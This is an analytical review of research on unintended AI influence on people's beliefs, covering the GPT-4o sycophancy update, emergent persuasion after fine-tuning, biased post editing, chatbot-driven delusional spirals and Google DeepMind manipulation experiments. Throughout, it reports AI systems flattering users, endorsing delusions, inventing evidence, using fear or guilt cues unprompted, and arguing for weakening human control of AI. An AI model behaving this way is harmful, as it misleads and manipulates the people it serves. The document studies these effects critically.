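Real users also seem to approve of some conversations that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude. Users tended to rate conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions favourably, at least in the short term. If a developer trained a model on such ratings, the gap that Shapira and colleagues describe could lead the training to favour the harmful replies. The ratings don't show that any developer has trained a model on them, or that the conversations changed anyone's mind.

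### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI used ratings of this kind in the GPT-4o update it released on 24 and 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, the model replied that the idea had potential.

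The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and more recent training data. OpenAI tested many of them separately first. The combined model did well on tests of mathematics, coding and general conversation. Its safety tests focused on harm that a malicious user might cause, and none of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy.

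OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their behaviour with that of people using the old one. Users liked the new model, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that they were also more likely to come back each day. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The test was an experiment on real people, the most informative kind on Gausen's list, but it measured whether users approved of the model, not how it affected their beliefs. Users' liking for flattery, which had distorted the training, also made the test results look good.

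Some staff noticed the problem before release, though accounts of what they noticed differ. OpenAI writes that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users. Three employees told them the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If their account is right, people inside the company had identified the specific fault, but the company gave more weight to the usage figures.

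Users complained as soon as the update came out. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring a version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, so the restored version had a milder form of the same fault. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also more persuasive than its predecessor in the *Levers* experiments, though nobody has shown that sycophancy was the reason.

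#### What caused the sycophancy

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account, it added that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

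This sounds like emergence in the non-additive sense, but simple addition could produce the same result. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 3 points above a flattering one, and three changes each add 1.2 points to the flattering reply. With any one change, the honest reply still scores 1.8 points higher. With all three, the flattering reply scores 0.6 points higher. Testing each change alone would reveal no problem, but anyone who added up the rewards could have predicted the switch. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not said how large the real effects were.

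The cause is plausible, particularly given the earlier experiments with simulated users, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish it by Woodward's standard. Restoring the old version removed every change at once, and OpenAI describes no test of retraining the model without the new reward but with everything else unchanged. It also calls its explanation an early assessment.

The general danger was well known. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that a researcher had described it in 2021, that Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and that sycophancy was against OpenAI's own guidelines for its models. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told them that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." A sycophancy test on the finished model would probably have caught the problem before release. That would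 have been enough to prevent it, and is easier than predicting the fault from the list of changes.

The unintended change in the model's behaviour is well documented, but we know much less about how the update affected people. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but there is no comparison group, and the cases occurred over many months, while the update was available for only a few days.

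### Persuasion that nobody asked for

A developer might also train a model to persuade for a harmless purpose, such as recommending products, and find that it persuades on other subjects too. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) points out that little is known about the persuasive techniques models use unasked. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested which changes to a model make it try to persuade people without being told to.

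The study used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and 600 claims ranging from plain facts to calls for violence. For each claim, a simulated user said they didn't believe it, and another AI judged whether the model's reply tried to change the user's mind. This measures how often the model attempts persuasion (its propensity), not whether the attempts work.

The original model already tried to persuade in response to 91 per cent of the harmless factual claims. Most users would want this, since a chatbot should disagree with someone who doubts a well-established fact. The concern is whether changing the model also makes it try to persuade people of claims it should not promote.

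Chang and colleagues first tried steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's activations while it writes, without changing the model itself. Patterns associated with being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up gave the model those traits but did not reliably increase its attempts to persuade. A pattern derived from 36 pairs of persuasive and unpersuasive replies did no better, whether they applied it at one stage of the model's processing or at all of them.

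Chang and colleagues then tried fine-tuning, further training that permanently changes the model. They trained one version on stereotypically evil replies and another on about 1,000 arguments on harmless topics, after removing all the deceptive ones. The table shows how often each version argued for three kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim | Original model | Trained on evil replies | Trained on harmless persuasion |
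|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 70% | 59% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 59% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 82% | 4% |

The rise in arguments for conspiracy theories after harmless training is the most striking result, because nothing in that training was false or malicious. The rise from 0 to 4 per cent in arguments for harmful acts is much weaker evidence. If each category contained 100 claims, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight.

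The results suggest that unintended persuasion has identifiable causes, since the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the training data. They give less reason to think that developers can predict it. Chang and colleagues had reason to suspect that narrow training might affect behaviour in other areas, because other researchers had found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly elsewhere. But that finding doesn't explain why harmless persuasion training raised the rate by 36 percentage points for conspiracy theories and barely changed it for controversial opinions, where it went from 78 to 77 per cent. Someone who had used steering to estimate the risk would have concluded that it was small.

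Part of the unevenness may come from the scoring, which counts only arguments for a claim. After the harmless training, the model often took a firm position against a claim, which the test recorded as no attempt at persuasion. The experiment also covers only one model and one set of persuasive arguments, and no person checked the AI judge's decisions. Even so, a developer could run the test before and after any new training without needing a theory of why persuasion spreads.

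### Changing the stance of other people's posts

An AI can influence the opinions of people who never talk to it. If someone asks a chatbot to improve a post and it makes the post more favourable to gun control, the change might affect the people who read it. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on this kind of task in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They gave the models human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics and told them to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. LinkedIn offered a similar feature for more than two years before withdrawing it.

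Five programs scored each text before and after editing, from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour). The changes did not cancel out, as they roughly would have if editing had only made posts more emphatic, moving supporters' posts up and opponents' posts down. One of the editing models, Gemma 3 12B, shifted posts in favour of every topic in the main analysis except atheism. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation* reports that different models moved posts in similar directions, towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and away from atheism and the death penalty.

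A model's stated opinions predict these shifts only moderately well. The correlation between a model's opinion and the direction in which it moved posts was 0.41, so opinions accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation. The prediction was wrong on atheism, because the models spoke favourably of it but made posts about it more hostile.

Testing the editing task itself is a much better guide to a model's biases. Models from different companies had similar biases, so a developer could use results from one model to make a reasonable first guess about another. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added political viewpoints to the system prompt, the biases moved in the expected directions. For example, the shift in favour of abortion shrank and eventually reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. The shifts are therefore regular enough to measure and partly control, although nobody has explained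 the one on atheism. Software produced the scores and no human readers took part, so we don't know whether people would notice the changes or be affected by them.

### How far the shifts might spread

To estimate the effect on a whole population, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model of how opinions spread. At each step, everyone's opinion becomes a weighted average:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts they see

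The number λ measures how stubborn a person is. An AI edits each post before others read it, moving it part of the way towards the AI's fixed opinion. The AI therefore acts like an extra neighbour who talks to everybody and never changes their mind.

Suppose the average opinion on some policy is 0.40 and the AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 0.80. A single round of editing raises the average opinion in posts by 0.04. But readers are influenced by the edited posts and then write slightly more favourable posts of their own, which the AI edits again. If everyone is equally stubborn and friends influence each other equally, the eventual shift is the single-edit shift multiplied by

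(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

where *m* is the share of the writer's own opinion that survives the edit, here 0.9. With λ = 0.3, the multiplier is 1.9 and the average settles at about 0.48. With λ = 0.1, it is 4.7, and the average reaches 0.59, which turns a population that leaned against the policy into one that leans in favour.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations in which only some users had their posts edited. They used the shifts they had measured in Gemma's edits and the real connections between about 80,000 Twitter users, but made up the users' opinions and stubbornness. In the most extreme case, the average opinion moved 8.9 times as far as a single round of editing would have moved it.

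The simulations assume that people who use the tool accept every edit and that readers respond to an edited post as they would to the writer's actual opinion. The amplification follows from these assumptions, so the simulations can't show that it happens. Kalla's experiment, in which eight weeks of hidden arguments barely changed anyone's opinions, is a reason to doubt that small nudges accumulate so easily. But his arguments came from a chatbot, and people may give more weight to a friend's post. Only an experiment that measured readers' opinions could settle this.

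### Tracing a bias to one instruction

The most convincing case of tracing is "Explain this post", a feature on X that uses the AI model Grok to give background on a post. X publishes the instructions Grok receives, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could recreate the feature. They ran it five times on each of 78 old posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Each explanation contained three statements, and another AI classified all 1,170 by the side they supported.

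For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of Grok's statements supported the writer's side and 10 per cent opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of its statements supported the writer's side and 4 per cent opposed it. Grok was 24 percentage points (9 to 38) more likely to support a pro-life writer than a pro-choice one, after adjustment for repeated statements about the same post.

The instructions contained four guidelines on what makes a good explanation, which Tsirtsis and colleagues removed one at a time. Only the guideline telling Grok to give "truthful and based insights" and to challenge mainstream narratives made a clear difference to the bias. ("Based" is internet slang for saying what you think regardless of who disapproves.) Including it increased the gap in support by 20 points (11 to 28), and without it the researchers could no longer distinguish the bias from zero.

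This is much stronger evidence of a cause than OpenAI gave for GPT-4o, because the researchers changed one sentence and kept the model, the posts and the other guidelines the same. It shows that a bias in a model's text can depend on one identifiable feature. It doesn't show that the bias was unintended, since X wrote the guideline and may have expected this kind of effect. The posts were from 2016 and covered one subject, and nobody measured whether the explanations changed readers' views of abortion.

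The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and a reader could reasonably have guessed beforehand that it would favour either side, or neither. X could have run the same test before launching the feature, with fewer than a hundred posts and five versions of the prompt. Knowing to test abortion, out of all the subjects people post about, would have been harder.

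## Influence that develops over repeated conversations

Tsirtsis and colleagues could find Grok's bias by reading single explanations. Other unintended influence may not show up in any single reply, because it builds up as a person and a chatbot respond to each other. This is emergence in the interactive sense. For premise 4 to hold here, a few features must determine how this influence builds up, and developers must be able to predict it.

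### How a feedback loop works

Suppose an amateur mathematician thinks he has noticed a new pattern in the prime numbers. A loop could develop in four steps:

1. He tells a chatbot that the pattern might be new.
2. The chatbot echoes the idea and calls it promising.
3. He takes this as confirmation and becomes more confident.
4. In his next message he calls the pattern a discovery, and the chatbot echoes the stronger claim.

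Two quantities are enough for a simple version. "Belief" is how many points his confidence has risen above its normal level, and "reply" is how strongly the chatbot endorses the idea, on the same scale. Each exchange then follows this rule:

reply = *s* × belief + *r* × previous reply

next belief = *k* × belief + *g* × reply

The number *s* measures how strongly the chatbot echoes the user, and *r* measures how closely it sticks to what it wrote before. The number *k* is the share of the user's extra confidence that would last until his next message without the chatbot. It falls if he sleeps on the idea or shows it to a sceptical friend. The number *g* is the weight he gives to the chatbot's reply.

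The table starts him at 10 points and sets *k* at 0.7 and *g* at 0.3. All these numbers are invented.

| Chatbot | After 10 exchanges | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak echo (*s* = 0.8, *r* = 0) | 5.4 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Strong echo (*s* = 1.2, *r* = 0) | 17.9 | 32.1 | 57.4 |
| Weak echo that sticks to earlier replies (*s* = 0.8, *r* = 0.3) | 12.8 | 18.5 | 26.7 |

Each exchange multiplies his extra confidence by 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94 with the weak echo, so it fades, and by 1.06 with the strong echo, so it grows. A chatbot can also start a runaway loop without exaggerating what the user has just written, if it builds on its own earlier praise as well (last row). In general, the extra confidence keeps growing when *k* + *g* × *s* ÷ (1 − *r*) is greater than 1.

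Confidence can't grow forever, so a more realistic rule would have it level off near certainty. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) develops a mathematical model in which it does. In the model, once flattery and agreement pass a critical threshold, they strengthen the user's initial view, and the user's opinion can then settle in either of two states, one of them delusional.

Influence of this kind would be both interactive and structured, since four numbers describe it. It would still be hard to predict for one person, because small differences in *k* compound over many exchanges and nobody can measure a person's resistance to flattery precisely enough to detect them. If *s* is 1 and *r* is 0, a user with a *k* of 0.68 has a multiplier of 0.98, and one with a *k* of 0.72 has a multiplier of 1.02. After 100 exchanges, the first user's 10 points have shrunk to 1.3 and the second user's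 have grown to 72.

### The part played by chance

Even identical users can end up with different beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who follows the rules of probability perfectly but assumes that the chatbot is impartial. She starts out undecided about whether vaccines are safe, and in the simulation they are safe. In each round she states one view, picked at random with a probability proportional to how much she currently believes it. A sycophantic reply then gives her whatever evidence best supports that view, even if the chatbot has to invent it.

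Each piece of evidence changes her odds by a factor of 1.5. If she happens to voice doubts first, her belief that vaccines are dangerous rises from 50 to 60 per cent, which makes her more likely to voice doubts again. Once she has received twelve more replies for one side than for the other, she is 99 per cent sure that side is right.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became 99 per cent sure of the false view. The share who did was clearly higher when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, and it reached 50 per cent when all of them were. Chatbots that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer users, so some of the effect came from echoing that opinion. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot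 could still choose which facts to mention. Warning users about sycophancy also helped only partly.

A developer could use this simulation to forecast how many users would be misled, but not which ones. Forecasting the rate would be enough for premise 4. But the simulation shows only that such a loop could mislead a perfectly rational person, and real people may trust a chatbot less, get bored, or ask someone else.

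### Loops between human and machine judgements

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested parts of such a loop on real people. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it gave that answer 65 per cent of the time.

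New participants then judged faces, saw the program's answer after each judgement and could change their own. Before they saw any of the program's answers, they answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. In the last block of trials, they did so in 61.4 per cent of their initial answers. They gave these initial answers before seeing the program's answer for that face, so they had learned its bias rather than simply copied it.

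When other people took the program's place, the bias did not grow. This was partly because people exaggerated the original bias less than the program did, and partly because participants deferred more to an AI. They changed their answer in 33 per cent of disagreements with the AI but only 11 per cent with a person. When Glickman and Sharot presented the AI as a person, the bias still grew, but only to 55.3 per cent.

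They also found out why the program exaggerated. When they trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, it reproduced the bias at the same size. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it called every group sad, because the bias was the only pattern it could use. This is good evidence for structure, since changing one feature of the training data changed the amplification as the researchers had predicted.

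In another task, participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. A biased program made them more biased, and an accurate one made them more accurate. The two effects were equally large, but participants noticed the accurate program's influence more. A feedback loop can therefore improve people's judgement, and people's own reports are a poor way to detect an AI's influence on them.

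In these experiments, the bias passed from one group of people to a program and then to a different group, and the program did not change in response to the second group. A chatbot, by contrast, adapts to the same person from message to message. Beliefs about one's life may also be harder to shift than snap judgements about faces.

### Reports of AI-reinforced delusions

The most serious claim about these loops is that they can produce or deepen delusions. Chandra and colleagues describe an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, had documented almost 300 cases by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote.

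Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose an explanation in which the user brings a mistaken belief, the chatbot validates it in a confident and friendly tone, and the strengthened belief shapes the chatbot's later replies. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. People with psychosis may be at particular risk because they tend to form firm beliefs on little evidence. Isolated people may be too, because they have fewer people to check their beliefs with.

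They also ran 300 simulated conversations, in which paranoia in the user's messages increased paranoia in the chatbot's and vice versa. But the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote both sides of each conversation, and the researchers had told it how paranoid or reassuring to be. They describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative.

A simpler explanation is that a person who is becoming ill may turn to a chatbot because of the illness. Radio and television have long supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. To look for evidence that could distinguish between these explanations, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. An AI classifier marked 15 per cent of the users' messages and 29 per cent of the chatbots' messages as endorsing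 a delusion.

They then estimated how much each side's past delusional messages raised the odds of another. The four paths correspond to the four numbers in the simple rule.

| Path | Turns for the influence to halve | Average multiplication of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot (*s*) | 0.46 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot to itself (*r*) | 2.52 | 3.0 |
| User to themselves (*k*) | 2.40 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot to user (*g*) | 0.81 | 1.5 |

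A user's delusional message had by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect soon faded. Over whole conversations, the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages mattered most. If this is right, making a chatbot less likely to agree with users would not address that stronger influence. Developers would also need to test whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing something false, as Mehta and colleagues recommend.

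A model that let the chatbot influence the user fitted the logs much better than one that didn't. This is some evidence for a loop, because a cause should help predict what comes after it. But a third factor could produce the same pattern. During a manic episode, for example, a user might write delusional messages for several hours, and the chatbot's echoes would then predict the user's next messages without causing them. Human raters also disagreed with about a third of the classifier's decisions to mark a user message as delusional. And all 19 people had given their logs to a study of chatbot harm, so the results describe conversations that had already gone badly.

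The strength of the path from chatbot to user also varied between people, averaging 1.25 on the model's scale with a standard deviation of 0.62. If the strengths follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall between 0.63 and 1.87, a threefold range. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 19 people, but a range anywhere near that wide would make individual outcomes very hard to forecast.

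### Memory, warmth and agreement as "dials"

If loops like these exist, developers may be able to weaken them. Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, treat a chatbot's output as testimony and suggest that settings such as memory, warmth and agreement affect how much weight the user gives that testimony. They compare adjusting these settings to giving a drug that changes how strongly the brain responds to social evidence. The same settings might support a patient in treatment or help an extremist group to recruit.

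This framework proposes causes that someone could vary, as the structured view requires, but it includes no experiment in which varying them changed anyone's beliefs. In the simple rule, more agreement would raise *s*, more warmth might raise *g*, and memory would carry *r* over from one conversation to the next.

Other researchers have tested some of the factors on the chatbot's side. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) describes research in which the opinions a model expressed drifted as its conversation history grew, even though nobody was trying to manipulate it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to be warmer, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, the warm models were also about 40 per cent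 more likely to reinforce a user's false belief, especially when the user expressed sadness.

The warmth result supports the idea of dials but also complicates it. Turning up warmth also increased agreement, so a later change in users' beliefs could come from either. By Woodward's standard, warmth and agreement may not be separate dials. Changes in a model's replies also don't show how those replies affect the people reading them. Measuring that requires randomly assigning people to different settings for weeks, as month-long steering experiments have begun to do.

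### Sycophancy without a change of opinion

An experiment with spoken conversations casts doubt on the role of agreement. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The model was instructed to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough in one group and that it had gone too far in another. In a third group, it was given no position. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

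The model told to argue "not far enough" moved opinions 0.96 points in that direction, and the one told to argue "too far" moved them 0.38 points the other way. With no assigned position, the model moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", which is direct evidence that a model can influence people without being instructed to. A developer could have found the direction of this influence by running the same small experiment before release.

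Another AI judged whether GPT-4o had been socially sycophantic, meaning that it reinforced the user's opinion and avoided really challenging it, either by agreeing or by disagreeing too mildly to pose a challenge. It judged GPT-4o sycophantic in 98 per cent of conversations with no assigned position and 87 per cent of the others. Sycophancy had no detectable association with opinion change, however (−0.05 points, with a 95 per cent interval of about −0.54 to 0.44).

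That interval is wide enough that the effect could be as large as the 0.37 points from the model with no assigned position. Almost every conversation was sycophantic, which left few others for comparison, roughly 40 out of 452 if the groups were about the same size. There could also be an echo effect that doesn't show up in the average. If flattery strengthened everyone's existing view, the two sides would move in opposite directions and the changes would cancel out.

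Frantzi and colleagues checked for an echo effect by testing whether the association depended on a person's starting opinion. An echo effect would have made people on both sides more extreme, but the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction (−0.13, interval about −0.31 to 0.05). Even at the top of that interval, someone who started 4 points from the middle of the scale would have moved only 0.2 points further out. This is fairly good evidence against a strong echo effect within a single conversation, but it isn't conclusive because the researchers observed sycophancy rather than assigning it at random.

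Participants whose conversations were sycophantic did, however, feel more in agreement with the AI, enjoy the conversation more and find it more persuasive. Over months, this could matter more than any immediate change of opinion, because people who enjoy a conversation are more likely to come back, as users did with the flattering GPT-4o update. Sycophancy would then keep people coming back, while something else, such as the model's arguments, changed their minds in each conversation.

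Sycophancy may also have effects that an opinion scale doesn't measure. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues. In that study, sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and made them trust and depend on the AI more. Telling someone that they were right in a quarrel may have a larger effect than praising their view of feminism, because few other people are in a position to correct that judgment.

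### Four weeks of arguments

A single conversation can't show whether influence accumulates. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 Italian adults, each of whom had four weekly conversations with one of four models about a single subject (climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation). After each session, participants rated how strong their original arguments still seemed and how much the conversation had changed their views.

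*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) found that people mostly kept their initial views. Half of the changes in ratings between consecutive sessions were about 10 points or less on a 100-point scale, and people with strong convictions rarely lost them. Participants who trusted AI more reported more change, as Costello and colleagues had found with conspiracy theories.

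This is weak evidence against runaway loops, because the chatbots were set up to challenge users rather than echo them. They had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the user's opening argument, and on-screen buttons encouraged users to challenge the chatbot in return. In the simple rule, a chatbot that pushes back has a low or negative *s*, so the rule also predicts that beliefs will settle. A fair test would need a second group whose chatbot agreed with them every week.

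The features the researchers measured, including personality, trust in AI and the emotional tone of the messages, explained 17 per cent of the variation in self-reported opinion change. Allowing each participant a personal baseline raised this to 55 per cent. Some participants therefore reported consistently more change than others from week to week, for reasons mostly not captured by the measured features. Some of these differences may reflect real susceptibility, but others may just reflect how people use a rating scale.

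The paper's title claims more than the data can support. The study had no group without an AI, so it can't show how much the conversations changed anyone's views. It relied on people's own reports of change, which the experiment with moving dots suggests are unreliable. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four sessions, and those who dropped out may have reacted differently.

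### Users who describe similar personas

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 forum post, discusses reports of users drawn into conversations with chatbot characters that resemble each other and share a mystical outlook. The chat logs that Mehta and colleagues studied contain related themes. Many of the 19 users believed that the chatbot was sentient or that they had made it sentient, and many developed pseudoscientific theories with mystical elements.

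If people with no contact with each other keep meeting the same character, it probably comes from something their conversations share, such as the model's training or the way it responds to spiritual questions. This would support premise 4, because a developer could look for the character before release by having simulated users raise such questions in thousands of long conversations.

But the users may not be independent. Someone who reads about a persona on a forum can ask their own chatbot to adopt it, and the persona would then spread between people without originating in the model. Whoever collects the reports may also select the mystical ones and overlook conversations that went wrong in other ways. Researchers could help separate these explanations by simulating users with no knowledge of the forum. If the persona still appeared in those conversations, and more often with one model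 than another, the model would be the more likely source.

The reports can't show how common the problem is. Dohnány and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at 700 million people a week. If one user in 100,000 had such an experience, there would be 7,000 cases, and if one in a million did, there would be 700, either of which could produce enough posts to fill a forum. The reports also can't show that the chatbot caused the beliefs, because they omit people who met a similar character and lost interest, and people who developed similar beliefs without using a chatbot.

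## Detecting influence from the conversation

Premise 5 is that the features behind influence leave readable signs that track the effect on people. These signs are easiest to look for in the text, because an auditor can read a conversation without access to the model's activations or the user's beliefs.

### From a list of mechanisms to a classifier

El-Sayed and colleagues proposed that developers look for the mechanisms of harmful persuasion as well as its results, because results depend on the person. An AI that persuades people to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight. A guilt trip interferes with reasoning no matter who receives it, so a developer can object to it without knowing the result. The researchers grouped the mechanisms into six kinds and ranked them by how likely each is to impair reasoning, though they describe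 the ranking as inexact and the list as a starting point.

| Mechanism | Examples | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human or an expert | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Threats, fearmongering, making people doubt their own memory | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Using a human name, simulating emotions | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, claiming shared interests | Intermediate |
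| Altering how choices appear | Leaving out relevant facts, adding a decoy option | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Adapting to the user's views or personality | Lower |

To turn an entry on this list into a classifier, a developer writes a definition and asks a language model whether a conversation fits it. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt usually helps. If that isn't accurate enough, the developer can train the model further on 100 to 10,000 labelled examples. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that someone determined to produce manipulative text can often get around classifiers that rely on a prompt alone.

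Many of the definitions also depend on facts outside the conversation, so a classifier that sees only the text has to guess whether they apply. For example, "Applications close on Friday" is a useful reminder unless there is no deadline, in which case it is false urgency. Similarly, nobody can tell whether a chatbot is exaggerating a danger without knowing how large the danger is.

### The Google DeepMind experiments

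Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether manipulative cues correlate with influence on people. They ran nine experiments with the company's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants, on three subjects in the UK, the US and India. In the policy experiments, participants rated their support for a proposal such as police use of live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two fictional supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects.

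A third of the participants then read cards with one-sided arguments. The rest talked with Gemini for at least five exchanges while it pursued a hidden goal, such as getting them to favour the risky fund. For half of these people, the system prompt told Gemini to use manipulative cues (explicit steering). For the other half, the prompt gave Gemini the goal without asking for these cues, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation (non-explicit steering).

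A language model acting as judge searched every reply in the policy conversations for eight cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- disparaging or blaming an outside group ("othering")
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies under explicit steering and 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering, so a model with a goal will sometimes use these tactics without being told to.

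The table shows how many people changed their views, calculated from the study's counts. "View strengthened" covers people who began neutral or on the AI's side and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. "Switched sides" covers people who began on the other side and crossed the midpoint.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
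| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: gave up bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
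| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: gave up bonus money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Conversations clearly beat the cards on most measures in policy and finance but on only one in health. This may be partly because the health cards, which looked like customer reviews, changed beliefs more than the cards in the other two subjects. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable, perhaps because Gemini's safety training made it cautious about medical topics.

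Results also differed detectably between participants in India and those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, participants in India were more willing to commit to an action, although their views strengthened less. As in the petition experiments, a larger effect on beliefs did not mean a larger effect on actions.

The last two columns matter most for premise 5. Explicit steering more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues in the policy conversations but had no detectable effect on any of the four policy outcomes. Across all three subjects, it detectably affected only three of the 12 outcomes: strengthened views in finance and both measures of belief in health. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative cues (its propensity) does not consistently predict how much people change (its efficacy), so developers should measure the two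 separately.

### Whether they counted the wrong cues

This result is compatible with a modest link. Before rounding, explicit steering produced more change than non-explicit steering in every row of the table. If the instruction made no difference, 12 independent comparisons would all show more change from explicit steering about once in 4,000 attempts. The real odds are less extreme because the same people contributed to several rows, but the pattern suggests a small effect that single comparisons could easily miss. For switching sides on policy, for example, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 10 points.

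Different cues may also have opposite effects. People changed their beliefs less in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more in conversations that contained othering or cast doubt on outside sources. A simple count of cues would hide both patterns. But Gemini's use of a cue may have depended on how the person was responding. If it appealed to guilt mostly when people were already resisting, guilt would be associated with less belief change even if it worked slightly better than the alternatives. None of the cues was detectably related to what people did.

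Another problem is deciding what counts as a cue. The judge was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples. On a harder set of replies, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, the judge agreed with ordinary human raters only 57 per cent of the time. Akbulut and colleagues also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On a small sample of hard cases, alpha was 0.15 between experts and the judge and −0.05 between experts and ordinary raters. This many errors make a count of cues noisy, which weakens any correlation between the count and outcomes.

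Akbulut and colleagues chose the eight cues because experts considered them the most serious threats to people's ability to reason for themselves, not because they were the most effective at changing minds. Other features of the text that the judge didn't measure, such as the number of factual claims, may predict influence better.

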